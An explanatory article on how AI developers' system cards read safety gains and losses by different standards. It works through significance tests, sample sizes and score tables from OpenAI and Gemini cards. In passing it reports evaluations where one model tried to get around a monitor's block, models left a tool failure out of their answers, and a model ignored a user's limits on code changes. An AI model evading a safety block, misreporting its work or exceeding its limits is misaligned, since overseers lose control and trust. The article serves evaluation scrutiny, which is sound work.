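# Asymmetric interpretation of gains and losses in alignment evaluation reports

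## What does it mean to read gains and losses by different standards?

When an AI developer releases a new model, it usually publishes test results that compare the model's safety with its predecessor's. Some scores rise and others fall. Asymmetric interpretation means applying a stricter standard of evidence to one direction of change than to the other. For example, a developer might accept each improvement as real but look for reasons to doubt each decline. An outside evaluator who believed every decline and doubted every improvement would also be interpreting the results asymmetrically.

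### System cards and their readers

The results appear in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists more than two dozen for the Gemini family alone. According to Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, the form goes back to 2019, when researchers proposed that trained machine-learning models come with short documents describing their intended use and performance. The California Legislature's *SB 53* now requires a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. The company may include that report in a system card or model card.

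Developers write system cards, but many kinds of people may read them. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) lists researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers and future auditors among the possible readers. Some readers assess what the cards report. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compares what developers had tested and cites system cards by page number. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong reviewed OpenAI's card for that model and doubted that its tests would detect new alignment problems.

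These readers see only a number, a comparison and a sentence of explanation, not the thousands of individual responses behind the score. Samadi argues that a card has to compress the record this way, and that the compression is accountable only if a reader can retrace the steps from result to claim. Asymmetric interpretation occurs at the last of these steps, when someone decides what a change in the number means.

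### What the tests measure

Most alignment and safety evaluations are propensity evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it is able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains examples of the main types. One group of tests measures how often the model handles harmful requests safely. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on these tests, so OpenAI also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

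Another group of tests checks whether the model stays within its authorised limits. In one, a second model blocks a command as unsafe, and the evaluators record whether the tested model accepts the block or tries to get around it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around it in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did. To test honesty, OpenAI gave the models tasks that need a search tool, made the tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra.

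A gain is an improvement on a safety metric, whether the number rises or falls, because higher numbers are better on some of these tests and worse on others. A loss is a change for the worse, which developers often call a regression.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the shared advice of nine countries and the European Union on running automated tests. The guidance excludes both propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results.

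### One score from prompt to publication

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gives the model a score of 0.868 in the "hate" category, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Errors can occur at each of the several stages that produce these scores.

OpenAI assembled conversations that represent difficult examples from real use, deliberately choosing cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A score of 0.868 therefore does not mean that 13% of ordinary conversations go wrong. A different selection of difficult cases would also have produced a somewhat different score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes performance on a test's fixed questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions even when the evidence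 that they differ on the wider set is weak.

The choice of prompts can also bias a comparison. OpenAI's Astra card explains that two earlier models did poorly on a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusal training) because attacker programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. A newer model has an advantage on such a set even without any improvement, so part of its gain may come from how the prompts were chosen.

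Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce an acceptable answer on one attempt and an unacceptable one on the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper introducing software for comparing evaluations, reports that two runs of one model can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two rival models. Evaluators can reduce this error by averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt, but this doesn't reduce error from the choice of prompts.

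A grader, which in automated testing is often another language model, then marks each response as acceptable or not. It can flag an acceptable response as a violation (a false positive) or miss a real violation (a false negative). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI investigated the hate score and attributed it to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Such requests do not violate its policies, so if that explanation is right, the test counted acceptable behaviour as unsafe.

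The share of responses that pass becomes the score, which is listed in a table beside the scores of earlier models. These scores are comparable only if the test has stayed the same. The Network advises using the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model being compared. Developers often have good reasons to revise their tests, but OpenAI warns in the Astra card that changes in policies, graders and datasets generally rule out direct comparison with scores found only in older cards. OpenAI reruns earlier models for the new table, but uses their latest versions, which may differ from those first released.

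Of the nine categories in the GPT-5.5 table, three improved on GPT-5.4 Thinking and six declined. OpenAI summarized these results by saying that the new model performs "on par" with the old one and that for most categories the regressions are not statistically significant.

### How far chance can move a score

If a fraction p of n independent prompts passes, the standard error of the pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). It measures how much the rate would typically vary if someone repeated the test with a new sample of similar prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting it next to every score. For a model that passes 95% of 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about one percentage point. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts.

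A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score. Here it runs from about 93.1% to 96.9%, which is the range of true pass rates compatible with the data. The true pass rate is the rate over all the similar prompts the evaluator might have used.

A significance test applies the same reasoning to a difference. Suppose the previous model passed 97% of its 500 prompts and the new one passes 95%. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 1.2 points. The confidence interval for the change then runs from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 0.4. Because the interval includes zero, the loss is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But the interval also includes a loss of more than four points. The test's chance of detecting a real change of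 a given size, such as a four-point loss, is called its statistical power.

If the new model had risen from 95% to 97%, the standard error would still be 1.2 points, and the gain would have failed the test just as the loss did.

When both models answer the same prompts, Miller advises comparing them prompt by prompt, which usually gives a narrower interval because the same prompts tend to be hard for both models. When prompts come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, the simple formula can overstate the precision. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

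A report that applies the same standard to gains and losses can still accept a gain and doubt a larger loss. In an example from Miller, one of two fictional models leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test and trails by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two others. Only the lead is significant, although it is the smallest difference, because the mathematics test has 5,000 separate questions. One of the other tests has 164, and the third has 250 questions repeated in ten languages. A report that accepted the lead and doubted both deficits would be applying one standard correctly. Counting how often a developer believes gains and doubts losses therefore can't establish asymmetric interpretation by itself.

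### The sign-reversal check

A better way to look for this asymmetry is the sign-reversal check, which is to imagine the change going the other way and ask whether the report's authors would have described it in the same words and scrutinized it as closely.

For the GPT-5.5 hate score, this means imagining that the score had risen from 0.868 to 0.943, and asking whether anyone at OpenAI would have gone through the responses, found the translation requests and added a footnote saying that the rise was not real. The card doesn't show whether they would have. But the footnote on hate is the only one in the table, and none of the three categories that improved has a comment on whether the grader had missed violations. On the other hand, OpenAI described the results only as "on par" and did not present the three gains as progress.

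An outsider can compare wording more easily than scrutiny, by finding a gain and a loss of similar size in the same document and checking how each is described. Good pairs can be scarce. In the health section of the same card, OpenAI called a fall of 0.7 points on one test "flat" and described rises on three others as improvements, but the smallest of those rises was 2.4 points, too large to make a good pair with the fall. Scrutiny is harder to compare because a card seldom records the checks that staff decided not to make.

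OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* card applies the same rule to gains and losses, marking every statistically significant change from the previous model with an asterisk. It determines significance with an exact paired McNemar test, which uses only the prompts where one model passed and the other failed, and measures whether the split is more lopsided than coin flips would readily produce. Two categories, gore and sexual content, received asterisks, both for losses. A three-point gain on nonviolent illicit behaviour did not meet the threshold for an asterisk.

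Asymmetric interpretation differs from leaving results out. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that a spokesperson had described one as "forthcoming". A missing card gives readers no numbers to interpret, but a developer that interprets gains and losses by different standards has still published the losses, so readers can dispute its explanation.

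Uneven reading also differs from fraud, because it can happen without a false statement or any intent to mislead. California law forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Someone who investigates only the disappointing results, and honestly reports what turns up, will find errors only among those results.

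### Four reasons for discounting a loss

Developers have four common reasons for giving a loss little weight. Any of them can be correct in a particular case, and each has a counterpart that would be a reason to discount a gain.

Lack of statistical significance is the most familiar reason to discount a loss. In the Astra card, OpenAI writes that performance on image tests "generally improved" and that the regression on hate is not statistically significant. The sentence gives a significance result only for the loss. It may well be right, since several small gains together can be good evidence of improvement even when none of them would be significant alone.

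A developer may also regard the test as saturated, meaning that top models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them usefully. If that makes a fall from 99% to 98% weak evidence, then a rise from 98% to 99% is weak evidence too. OpenAI retired two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them. On a related test, it used the same word to describe a success, reporting that Astra had "saturated robustness at 99.99%".

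Grader error can also explain an apparent loss, as with the translation requests. OpenAI raised this possibility more tentatively elsewhere in the GPT-5.5 card. An estimate from representative ChatGPT conversations suggested that the new model fabricated facts more often, but OpenAI believed that its process for removing personal details might be producing false positives that affected the two models unequally. It promised to investigate further. An apparent gain could likewise arise if the grader misses more of the new model's violations than of the old one's.

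Finally, a loss can be real but minor. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on internal coding work, it estimated that the model was slightly more misaligned than its predecessor, with nearly all of the misbehaviour at low severity. OpenAI accepted the loss as real and named some of the behaviours that had significantly increased, such as ignoring a user's limits on what code to change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) combines this reason with the previous one, reporting after a manual review that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or "not egregious". Severity also matters for gains, because an improvement is worth less if the violations that the new model avoided were not egregious either.

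## How do Google's Gemini model cards describe gains and losses in safety?

In eight Gemini model cards published between June 2025 and September 2026, Google DeepMind stated that losses were "overwhelmingly" false positives or not egregious. Each card also has a short table of automated safety results, which all but the earliest introduce with an overall verdict. Because the cards are so similar, an outsider can compare how one developer describes gains and losses of almost equal size on tests with the same names.

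### What the signs mean

Each card compares a new model with an older one on five measures. Text-to-text safety measures how often the model's answers to written prompts break Google's content policies, which cover topics such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. Multilingual safety and image-to-text safety apply the same policies to several languages and to prompts with images, respectively. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports these three figures as changes in the violation rate, so a negative number is an improvement.

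The fourth measure is the tone of the model's refusals, where a plus sign means a gain. Google acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Flash could still come across as "preachy". The fifth measure, unjustified refusals, covers borderline prompts that the model could have answered safely. Lower scores are better on this measure, which replaced one for instruction following where higher scores were better.

A plus sign can mean either a gain or a loss in safety, depending on the measure. In earlier cards, readers had to work out which from colours and footnotes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) print "Lower is better" or "Higher is better" beside each figure.

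Google has also dropped a label that it used to attach to losses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), like the Gemini 3 Pro card, tag every loss as "non-egregious" but do not tag any gains.

The figures are differences in percentage points, and Google does not publish the rates behind them. A 10.4-point gain in safety could mean that the violation rate fell from 30% to 19.6% or from 11% to 0.6%. Readers can easily mistake percentage points for percent changes. The OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, describes the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as generating "4.1% more unsafe text". The violation rate had risen by 4.1 points, which would be 41% more unsafe text if the rate started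 at 10%.

The table below gives the changes in percentage points, with losses in bold. It stops just before the card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind dates to 13 October 2026.

| New model (and older model) | Text safety | Multilingual safety | Image safety | Tone | Unjustified refusals | Google's overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash preview, April 2025 (2.0 Flash) | **+4.1** | −0.49 | **+9.6** | +10.1 | not listed | none |
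| 2.5 Flash, June 2025 (2.0 Flash) | **+8.7** | **+1.55** | **+12.9** | +12.7 | not listed | none |
| 3 Pro, November 2025 (2.5 Pro) | −10.4 | **+0.2** | **+3.1** | +7.9 | **+3.7** | "outperforms" on safety and tone |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 (2.5 Flash) | −3.1 | **+0.1** | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 | "outperforms" on safety and tone |
| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 (3 Pro) | **+0.10** | **+0.11** | −0.33 | +0.02 | −0.08 | "outperforms" on safety and tone |
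| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 (3 Flash) | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | **+0.8** | "outperforms" on safety and tone |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 (3.5 Flash) | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | **−3.31** | **+0.25** | "outperforms" on multilingual and content safety |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 (3.6 Flash) | **+1.17** | −0.48 | 0 | **−0.47** | **+0.84** | "performs similarly" on safety and tone |
| 3.8 Flash, September 2026 (3.7 Flash) | −0.4 | **+5.4** | 0 | +0.2 | **+1.1** | "performs similarly" on safety and tone; non-English safety "regressed slightly" |

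A simple average of the three safety columns makes the verdicts easier to compare, although Google does not publish one and the three tests may not deserve equal weight. The average improved in five cards, by 0.04 to 2.4 points, and each time Google wrote that the new model "outperforms" the old one. It worsened by 0.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and by 1.7 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and both times Google wrote "performs similarly". Google had written "outperforms" for Gemini 3 Flash, whose average improved by 1.8 points, about as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash's worsened. The average worsened by 7.7 points for the June version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google gave no overall verdict.

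### "Outperforms" in the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro cards

Gemini 3 Pro improved on two of the five measures and got worse on three. Google DeepMind nevertheless wrote that it "outperforms" the older model "across both safety and tone" and keeps unjustified refusals low. The claim that it outperforms the older model is defensible as a statement about the total, since the 10.4-point gain on text is much larger than the losses of 0.2 and 3.1 points on the other two safety tests. But "across" suggests that it improved on every measure of safety and tone.

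The second half describes the level of unjustified refusals instead of the change. They rose by 3.7 points, and a reader who doesn't know the starting rate can't judge whether the result is still low. A month later, Google used the same words about Gemini 3 Flash, whose unjustified refusals had fallen by 10.4 points. Readers couldn't tell from this wording that refusals had risen in the first card or fallen so much in the second.

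Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety and tone scores differed only slightly from its predecessor's. Text and multilingual safety each worsened by about a tenth of a point, image safety improved by a third of a point, and tone rose by 0.02. Google DeepMind again wrote that the model "outperforms" its predecessor on safety and tone. Two sentences later, it called the results "consistent with" the older model's, and its human testers found "similar" safety. Both descriptions fit the table better than "outperforms."

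Chance could easily have produced changes this small. If about 5% of answers broke the policies and the two models' results were independent, a difference of 0.1 points would need about 365,000 prompts per model to be statistically significant. A rise of 5.4 points from the same starting rate would need fewer than 200. Google publishes neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals, so readers can't tell which of the small changes reflect real differences between the models. Google still labels the two losses "non-egregious", which encourages readers to discount them, but counts the 0.02 gain on tone towards the verdict.

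Carelessness could explain some of this. The sentence beginning "Overall" is identical in four consecutive cards in the table apart from the model names, and a footnote in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card still says tone was measured against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the comparison model for Gemini 3 Pro. Someone may have copied the old text. But Google revised the sentence in July 2026 and kept the word "outperforms". It changed that word to "performs similarly" in August, when the safety average worsened by 0.2 points, the first time it had worsened among the Gemini 3 models in the table. Google had previously used "outperforms" for an average gain of only 0.04 points.

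### Two changes of almost the same size

The gain and loss closest in size come from two model cards that Google published six weeks apart. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 5.45 points better than its predecessor on multilingual safety, and Google DeepMind wrote that it "outperforms" the previous model on multilingual and content safety. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 5.4 points worse than its predecessor on multilingual safety. Google DeepMind wrote that this model "performs similarly" to the previous one and that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly", though it had not called the earlier gain slight.

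Google deserves credit for stating the September loss in words, directly above the table. In August, when text safety worsened by 1.17 points, it wrote only that Gemini 3.7 Flash "performs similarly". In July, it had used a 1.35-point gain in text safety as part of its case for "outperforms".

One reason for caution about the multilingual pair is that the rest of the results differed. Gemini 3.6 Flash also improved on text, while Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed on the other safety tests, so "similar overall, worse in other languages" is a fair summary of the September card taken alone. Whether Google was consistent depends on what it would have written if all the September changes had gone the other way. It would have had to write "performs similarly" and note that multilingual safety had "improved slightly". That seems unlikely, because Google wrote "outperforms" when the average gain was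 0.04 points.

The other reason is Google's warning, in every card, that it has improved its tests and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. A point on the July test may not equal a point on the September test, so 5.45 and 5.4 may be less similar than they look. However, each figure compares two models within a single card, and the test would have to change a great deal to turn a clear gain into a slight loss.

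The warning matters more to anyone who follows one measure over several releases. Image safety in the Flash models worsened by 12.9 points in June 2025, improved by 2.3 points in December and showed no change in the next four cards. Adding these up would suggest that Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks the policies on image prompts over ten points more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did. The sum may be badly wrong because the tests changed along the way, but readers can't rule out such an increase from cards that each compare a model only with the previous one.

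Google has also treated tone differently depending on whether it improved or worsened. Tone improved in the four cards that use the template, and all four verdicts cover "both safety and tone". When tone fell by 3.31 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google left it out of the verdict and wrote separately that the "slight regressions" did not affect the model's overall safety. That may be true, since a model can sound preachy and still refuse when it should. But by the same reasoning, the 8.9-point gain in tone two months earlier would not have affected overall safety either.

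### What "not egregious" can support

Google says it expects its automated results to vary, so it reviews flagged content for "egregious or dangerous material". It then gives two explanations for the losses, false positives and genuine but mild violations. If most of the flagged answers were false positives, the loss may not be real, but if most were mild violations, the model did get worse. Google has never said how many of the cases were of each kind.

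Low severity can be a good reason to worry less about a loss in safety. An evaluation that counts a mildly suggestive story and instructions for violence as one violation each measures harm poorly. But the argument requires comparing severity in both models, and a review of only the new model's flagged answers doesn't do that. Suppose an old model commits 50 violations on 1,000 prompts, one of them egregious, and a new model commits 100, five of them egregious. A reviewer could truthfully report that 95% of the new model's violations were not egregious, even though egregious violations had risen fivefold. Reporting the rate of egregious violations for each model would show the increase.

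The same comparison would also test the gains, since Gemini 3 Pro's 10.4-point improvement on text might come mostly from avoiding mild violations. Google may well have reviewed flagged answers from the text test too, because its description of the review isn't limited to tests with losses, but it reports a finding only about the losses. A review of flagged answers also can't find violations that the grader missed.

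Google also does not state how many answers its staff reviewed, how many reviewers there were or whether they knew which model had written each answer. It does not define "egregious", which is an especially puzzling word for unjustified refusals, where the model has produced no harmful material. "Overwhelmingly" implies that some of the cases were both real and egregious, but Google does not say how many.

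The Gemini model cards have used the same wording for losses ranging from 0.1 to 12.9 points. The earliest version, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the most informative. In it, Google DeepMind added that the losses were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction, so readers could judge whether the losses mattered. The later cards give no such detail, even for the 5.4-point multilingual loss, where readers might want to know which languages and policies were involved.

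Critics were complaining about thin reporting before most of these cards appeared. When Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025, Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called its safety information "meager". Google replied that a fuller technical report would follow with the final model.

### Google's reasons for accepting the losses

Google's explanation for losses in safety is strongest for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The April preview lost 4.1 points on text and 9.6 on images, and these figures drew public attention. The version that Google released generally in June lost more, 8.7 and 12.9 points. Google explained that it had worked on instruction following, and that new models were more willing to engage with prompts that older ones "may have incorrectly refused". The score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 30.1 points in the preview and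 33.5 in the final version.

This trade-off is plausible because a model that refuses fewer borderline requests will help more people but also have more chances to violate a policy. The concentration of losses in creative writing fits this account, and so does the growth in both the losses and the instruction-following score between April and June. The trade-off would explain why the violation rate rose and give a reason to tolerate the rise, but it doesn't show that the added violations are false positives.

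Greater willingness to answer does not easily explain the losses in the later cards. It should have reduced unjustified refusals, but in Gemini 3 Pro these rose by 3.7 points while image safety worsened, and in Gemini 3.8 Flash they rose by 1.1 points alongside the multilingual loss. Both models became more likely to refuse acceptable requests and more likely to break the policies, at least on these sets of prompts. Gemini 3 Flash improved substantially on both refusals and text safety, so one doesn't have to come at the expense of the other.

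Google also uses evidence from outside the automated table. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, evaluators outside the development team ran separate tests and withheld the prompts from the developers so that nobody could tune the model to them. They found safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the later models, specialist teams did manual red teaming, in which they tried to make the model misbehave. All seven of these models met the child-safety thresholds that Google requires for launch, which apply in the same way whether a score has risen or fallen.

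These checks are a better reason for accepting a loss than the tag is, because they could have found a serious problem that the automated tests missed. However, Google reports only their conclusions. In six of the seven later cards, it says the red teams found "similar or improved" content safety compared with the previous model, without saying which. The September card for Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of the six, and Google does not say whether its red teams tested the model in any language other than English.

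## What does "not statistically significant" show about a decline?

Google DeepMind discounts losses by calling them mild or mistaken. OpenAI runs significance tests, and in its 2026 system cards it often cites the results as the reason not to worry about a loss. "Not statistically significant" means that chance alone could fairly easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed. It does not mean that nothing changed. How reassuring the result is depends largely on the number of prompts, which OpenAI does not publish for most of these tests.

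### Significant gains in March, insignificant losses in April

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking in nine categories of disallowed content. Two scores rose, six fell and one stayed at the maximum of 1.000. OpenAI wrote that the new model "generally performs on par" with the old one, with "statistically significant improvements" on nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm. It did not mention the six declines, so readers can't tell whether any of them was significant.

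The largest gain was 7.7 points, in the score for nonviolent illicit behaviour (from 0.923 to 1.000), and the largest loss was 7.8 points, in the score for violence (from 0.909 to 0.831). There may be a good statistical reason for mentioning only the gain, because pass rates near 100% vary less from sample to sample. The gain becomes significant with roughly 50 to 80 prompts per model, depending on the test, while the loss needs 140 or more. The violence scores in OpenAI's later cards fit a set of 65 prompts. If the March set was about that size, the loss would not have been significant under the test that found the gain significant.

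In March, OpenAI named the gains that were statistically significant. In April, it reported significance only for losses, writing that GPT-5.5's regressions were not significant "for most categories". It did not say which losses were exceptions, or whether there were any. If "most" refers to the six categories that fell, up to two of the losses could have been significant.

The table shows the scores from both cards. GPT-5.2 has two columns because its scores changed between March and April. GPT-5.4's nine scores are identical in the two cards. The rows are ordered from GPT-5.5's largest gain over GPT-5.4 to its largest losses.

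| Category | GPT-5.2, March card | GPT-5.2, April card | GPT-5.4, both cards | GPT-5.5, April card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Violence | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.979 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.923 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Sexual content | 0.961 | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.941 |
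| Self-harm | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.959 |
| Hate | 0.979 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |

OpenAI's remarks on its image tests follow a similar pattern. In March, OpenAI wrote that a half-point loss on erotic images had "low statistical significance", but it gave no significance result for four gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points in the same table. When all four image scores fell in April, OpenAI called the "minor regressions" not significant. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, repeats that sentence, and in September OpenAI wrote much the same about GPT-6 Astra's one image loss, on hate.

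OpenAI's wording treated gains and losses more evenly later in September, when it added results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the image tests, it reported that both models improved significantly on erotic content and that neither regressed significantly. On simulated mental-health conversations, it wrote that the "observed differences" were not significant, a phrase that covers both gains and losses. It also named the losses it discounted on the main content tests: extremism for Sol and sexual content involving minors for Luna.

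### Two significant gains that did not last

In March, OpenAI announced two gains over GPT-5.2 as significant improvements. Both gains were smaller when measured against the April scores for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 fell back to about GPT-5.2's level. The three models scored 0.993, 1.000 and 0.993 on nonviolent illicit behaviour, and 0.961, 0.987 and 0.959 on self-harm. OpenAI did not mention that the gains had disappeared.

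The same evaluations moved by about the same amount in opposite directions, but this is not a clean sign-reversal check because OpenAI ran its March significance tests on the March scores, where the gains were larger. On nonviolent illicit behaviour, the gain shrank from 7.7 points in the March card to 0.7 in the April one. The published decimals suggest a set of roughly 300 prompts, so 0.7 points is about two answers. A change that small would not be significant on any ordinary test, whether it was a gain or a loss.

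OpenAI warns that scores for earlier models "may vary slightly", but seven points is more than a slight change. GPT-5.1's score on the same test moved even further, from 0.837 to 0.990. A change in the test or its grading would explain this more easily than large improvements in two older models, but OpenAI does not give the cause. Such changes are not unusual. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a harassment score of 0.859 in that model's own card, then 0.810 in March.

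A significance test does not account for this kind of error, because it assumes that the model, the grader and the scoring rules stay the same. A gain can therefore pass the test in one card and largely disappear in the next. Losses can disappear too. Two of GPT-5.4's six losses, on hate and on sexual content involving minors, became gains when measured against the April scores for GPT-5.2.

### How large a loss can the test detect?

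A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real change. Power increases with the number of prompts and the size of the change, and it decreases if the evaluator requires stronger evidence. When power is high, a non-significant result is good evidence against a large change, because the test would probably have found one. When power is low, the result is likely to be non-significant whether or not the model got worse. "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" makes this point in a 1995 note by the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland in the *British Medical Journal*.

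GPT-5.5's extremism score shows how much depends on sample size. It fell from 1.000 to 0.925, the joint largest loss in the table. OpenAI does not publish the number of prompts, but the smallest number that fits the published scores is 53. In the July card, two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 0.981 on the same test. If each failed one prompt, the set had 52, 53 or 54 prompts, since one failure in 51 would give 0.980 and one in 55 would give 0.982. Of those sizes, only 53 can also produce GPT-5.5's 0.925 (49 of 53) and the third GPT-5.6 model's 0.962 (51 of 53).

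So 53 is the smallest size that fits, assuming that every model answered the same number of prompts. Twice as many would fit equally well, as would various larger numbers. The choice matters because the same published scores lead to opposite conclusions:

| | 53 prompts per model | 106 prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 0 and 4 | 0 and 8 |
| p-value (Fisher's exact test, two-sided) | 0.12 | 0.007 |
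| 95% interval for the change | gain of 1 point to loss of 18 | loss of 2 to 14 points |
| Power to detect a real fall from 100% to 92.5% | 21% | 82% |

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally likely to fail. With 53 prompts, it is above the usual 0.05 threshold, so OpenAI could correctly call the loss non-significant. With 106 prompts, it is far below that threshold. Comparing the models prompt by prompt, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Instant, would barely change either result, because only GPT-5.5 had any failures.

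The power figures come from counting how many failures the test requires. If GPT-5.4 passes everything, GPT-5.5 must fail at least six prompts for the difference to be significant, whether the set has 53 prompts or 106. A model with a true failure rate of 7.5% would average four failures in 53 prompts and reach six only about a fifth of the time. In 106 prompts, it would average eight failures and usually reach six. The real loss would have to be about 14.5 points for the smaller set to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

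If the set had 53 prompts, a "not statistically significant" result is very weak evidence about the change in extremism. The interval includes both no change and a rise in failures from none to nearly one in five. The result gives little reassurance because the test would miss a real loss of the observed size about four times in five.

Results from other models make chance a less likely explanation. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 1.000 on extremism, while GPT-5.5 and all three versions of GPT-5.6 scored lower. At 53 prompts each, the first three models gave 159 answers without a failure, and comparing those with GPT-5.5's four failures lowers the p-value to about 0.004. That figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because the three models presumably answered the same prompts and OpenAI may have changed the test or its grader between models. Still, a comparison with only one predecessor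 leaves out relevant evidence in the same row.

### Which losses were the exceptions?

If most of the declines were not statistically significant, the obvious candidates for exceptions are extremism and hate, which each fell by 7.5 points. The footnote about translation requests covers the hate score, but OpenAI did not comment on extremism separately.

Self-harm is another candidate. Its loss was only 2.8 points, but smaller changes can be significant on larger tests. By the standard formula for two independent samples, the March gain from 0.953 to 0.987 would need about 190 prompts per model to be significant, and the April loss from 0.987 to 0.959 would need about 255. With 200 prompts per model, OpenAI could have applied the same rule to both changes and called the gain significant and the loss non-significant.

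The April row contains both 0.961 and 0.959, which suggests a larger set of prompts, because one more failure on a small set would change the score by more than 0.002. If all four models in the row answered the same number of prompts once each, the smallest number that reproduces every score is 458. With 458 prompts, GPT-5.4 would have had 6 failures and GPT-5.5 would have had 19, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The loss would then be significant and would reverse an improvement that OpenAI had announced seven weeks earlier. The assumption may be wrong, since some answers could have gone ungraded or OpenAI could have carried over scores from an older version of the test.

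In July, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5's self-harm score as 0.917 instead of the 0.959 in the April card. GPT-5.4's score was still listed as 0.987. On these figures, the decline was 7 points, compared with 2.8 in the April card, where only the word "most" suggested that the decline might matter.

OpenAI could have settled this by printing the number of prompts beside each score and an asterisk beside each significant loss. It does publish 95% intervals for some jailbreak tests in the Astra card, but intervals would be more useful for the small losses. The gains on those jailbreak tests are so large that readers hardly need them. On one set of severe biological prompts, for example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and Astra 98.2%.

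### Small losses can add up

Many losses together can be good evidence that a model got worse, even if no single loss is significant. OpenAI already counts gains this way. It reports that GPT-6 Sol beat its predecessor on all six tests for users under 18, and that GPT-6 Luna beat its own predecessor on five of the six. It adds that Luna's one loss, on self-harm, is not significant, but does not say whether any of the five gains was. Six gains out of six is still some evidence of improvement, because that result would be unusual if nothing had changed.

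A sign test makes this reasoning exact by counting only the direction of each change, not its size. If there were no real change, and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the number of falls would behave like the number of heads in a series of coin flips. The p-value is the probability, under these assumptions, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, in either direction.

Besides the nine content categories, the GPT-5.5 card has tables for image inputs, simulated mental-health conversations and prompt injection. Across these four tables, 14 of 17 scores fell compared with GPT-5.4. Coin flips would produce a split that uneven about 1.3% of the time. But the result depends on which tables go into the count, as these alternatives show:

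| Scores counted | Fell | Rose | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5: content, images, mental health and prompt injection | 14 | 3 | 0.013 |
| The same, without the hate score that OpenAI explained | 13 | 3 | 0.02 |
| The same as the first row, without two tests where GPT-5.4 already scored 1.000 | 12 | 3 | 0.035 |
| The first row plus data destruction and user confirmations, without ties | 15 | 6 | 0.08 |
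| All of these plus the four health scores | 16 | 9 | 0.23 |
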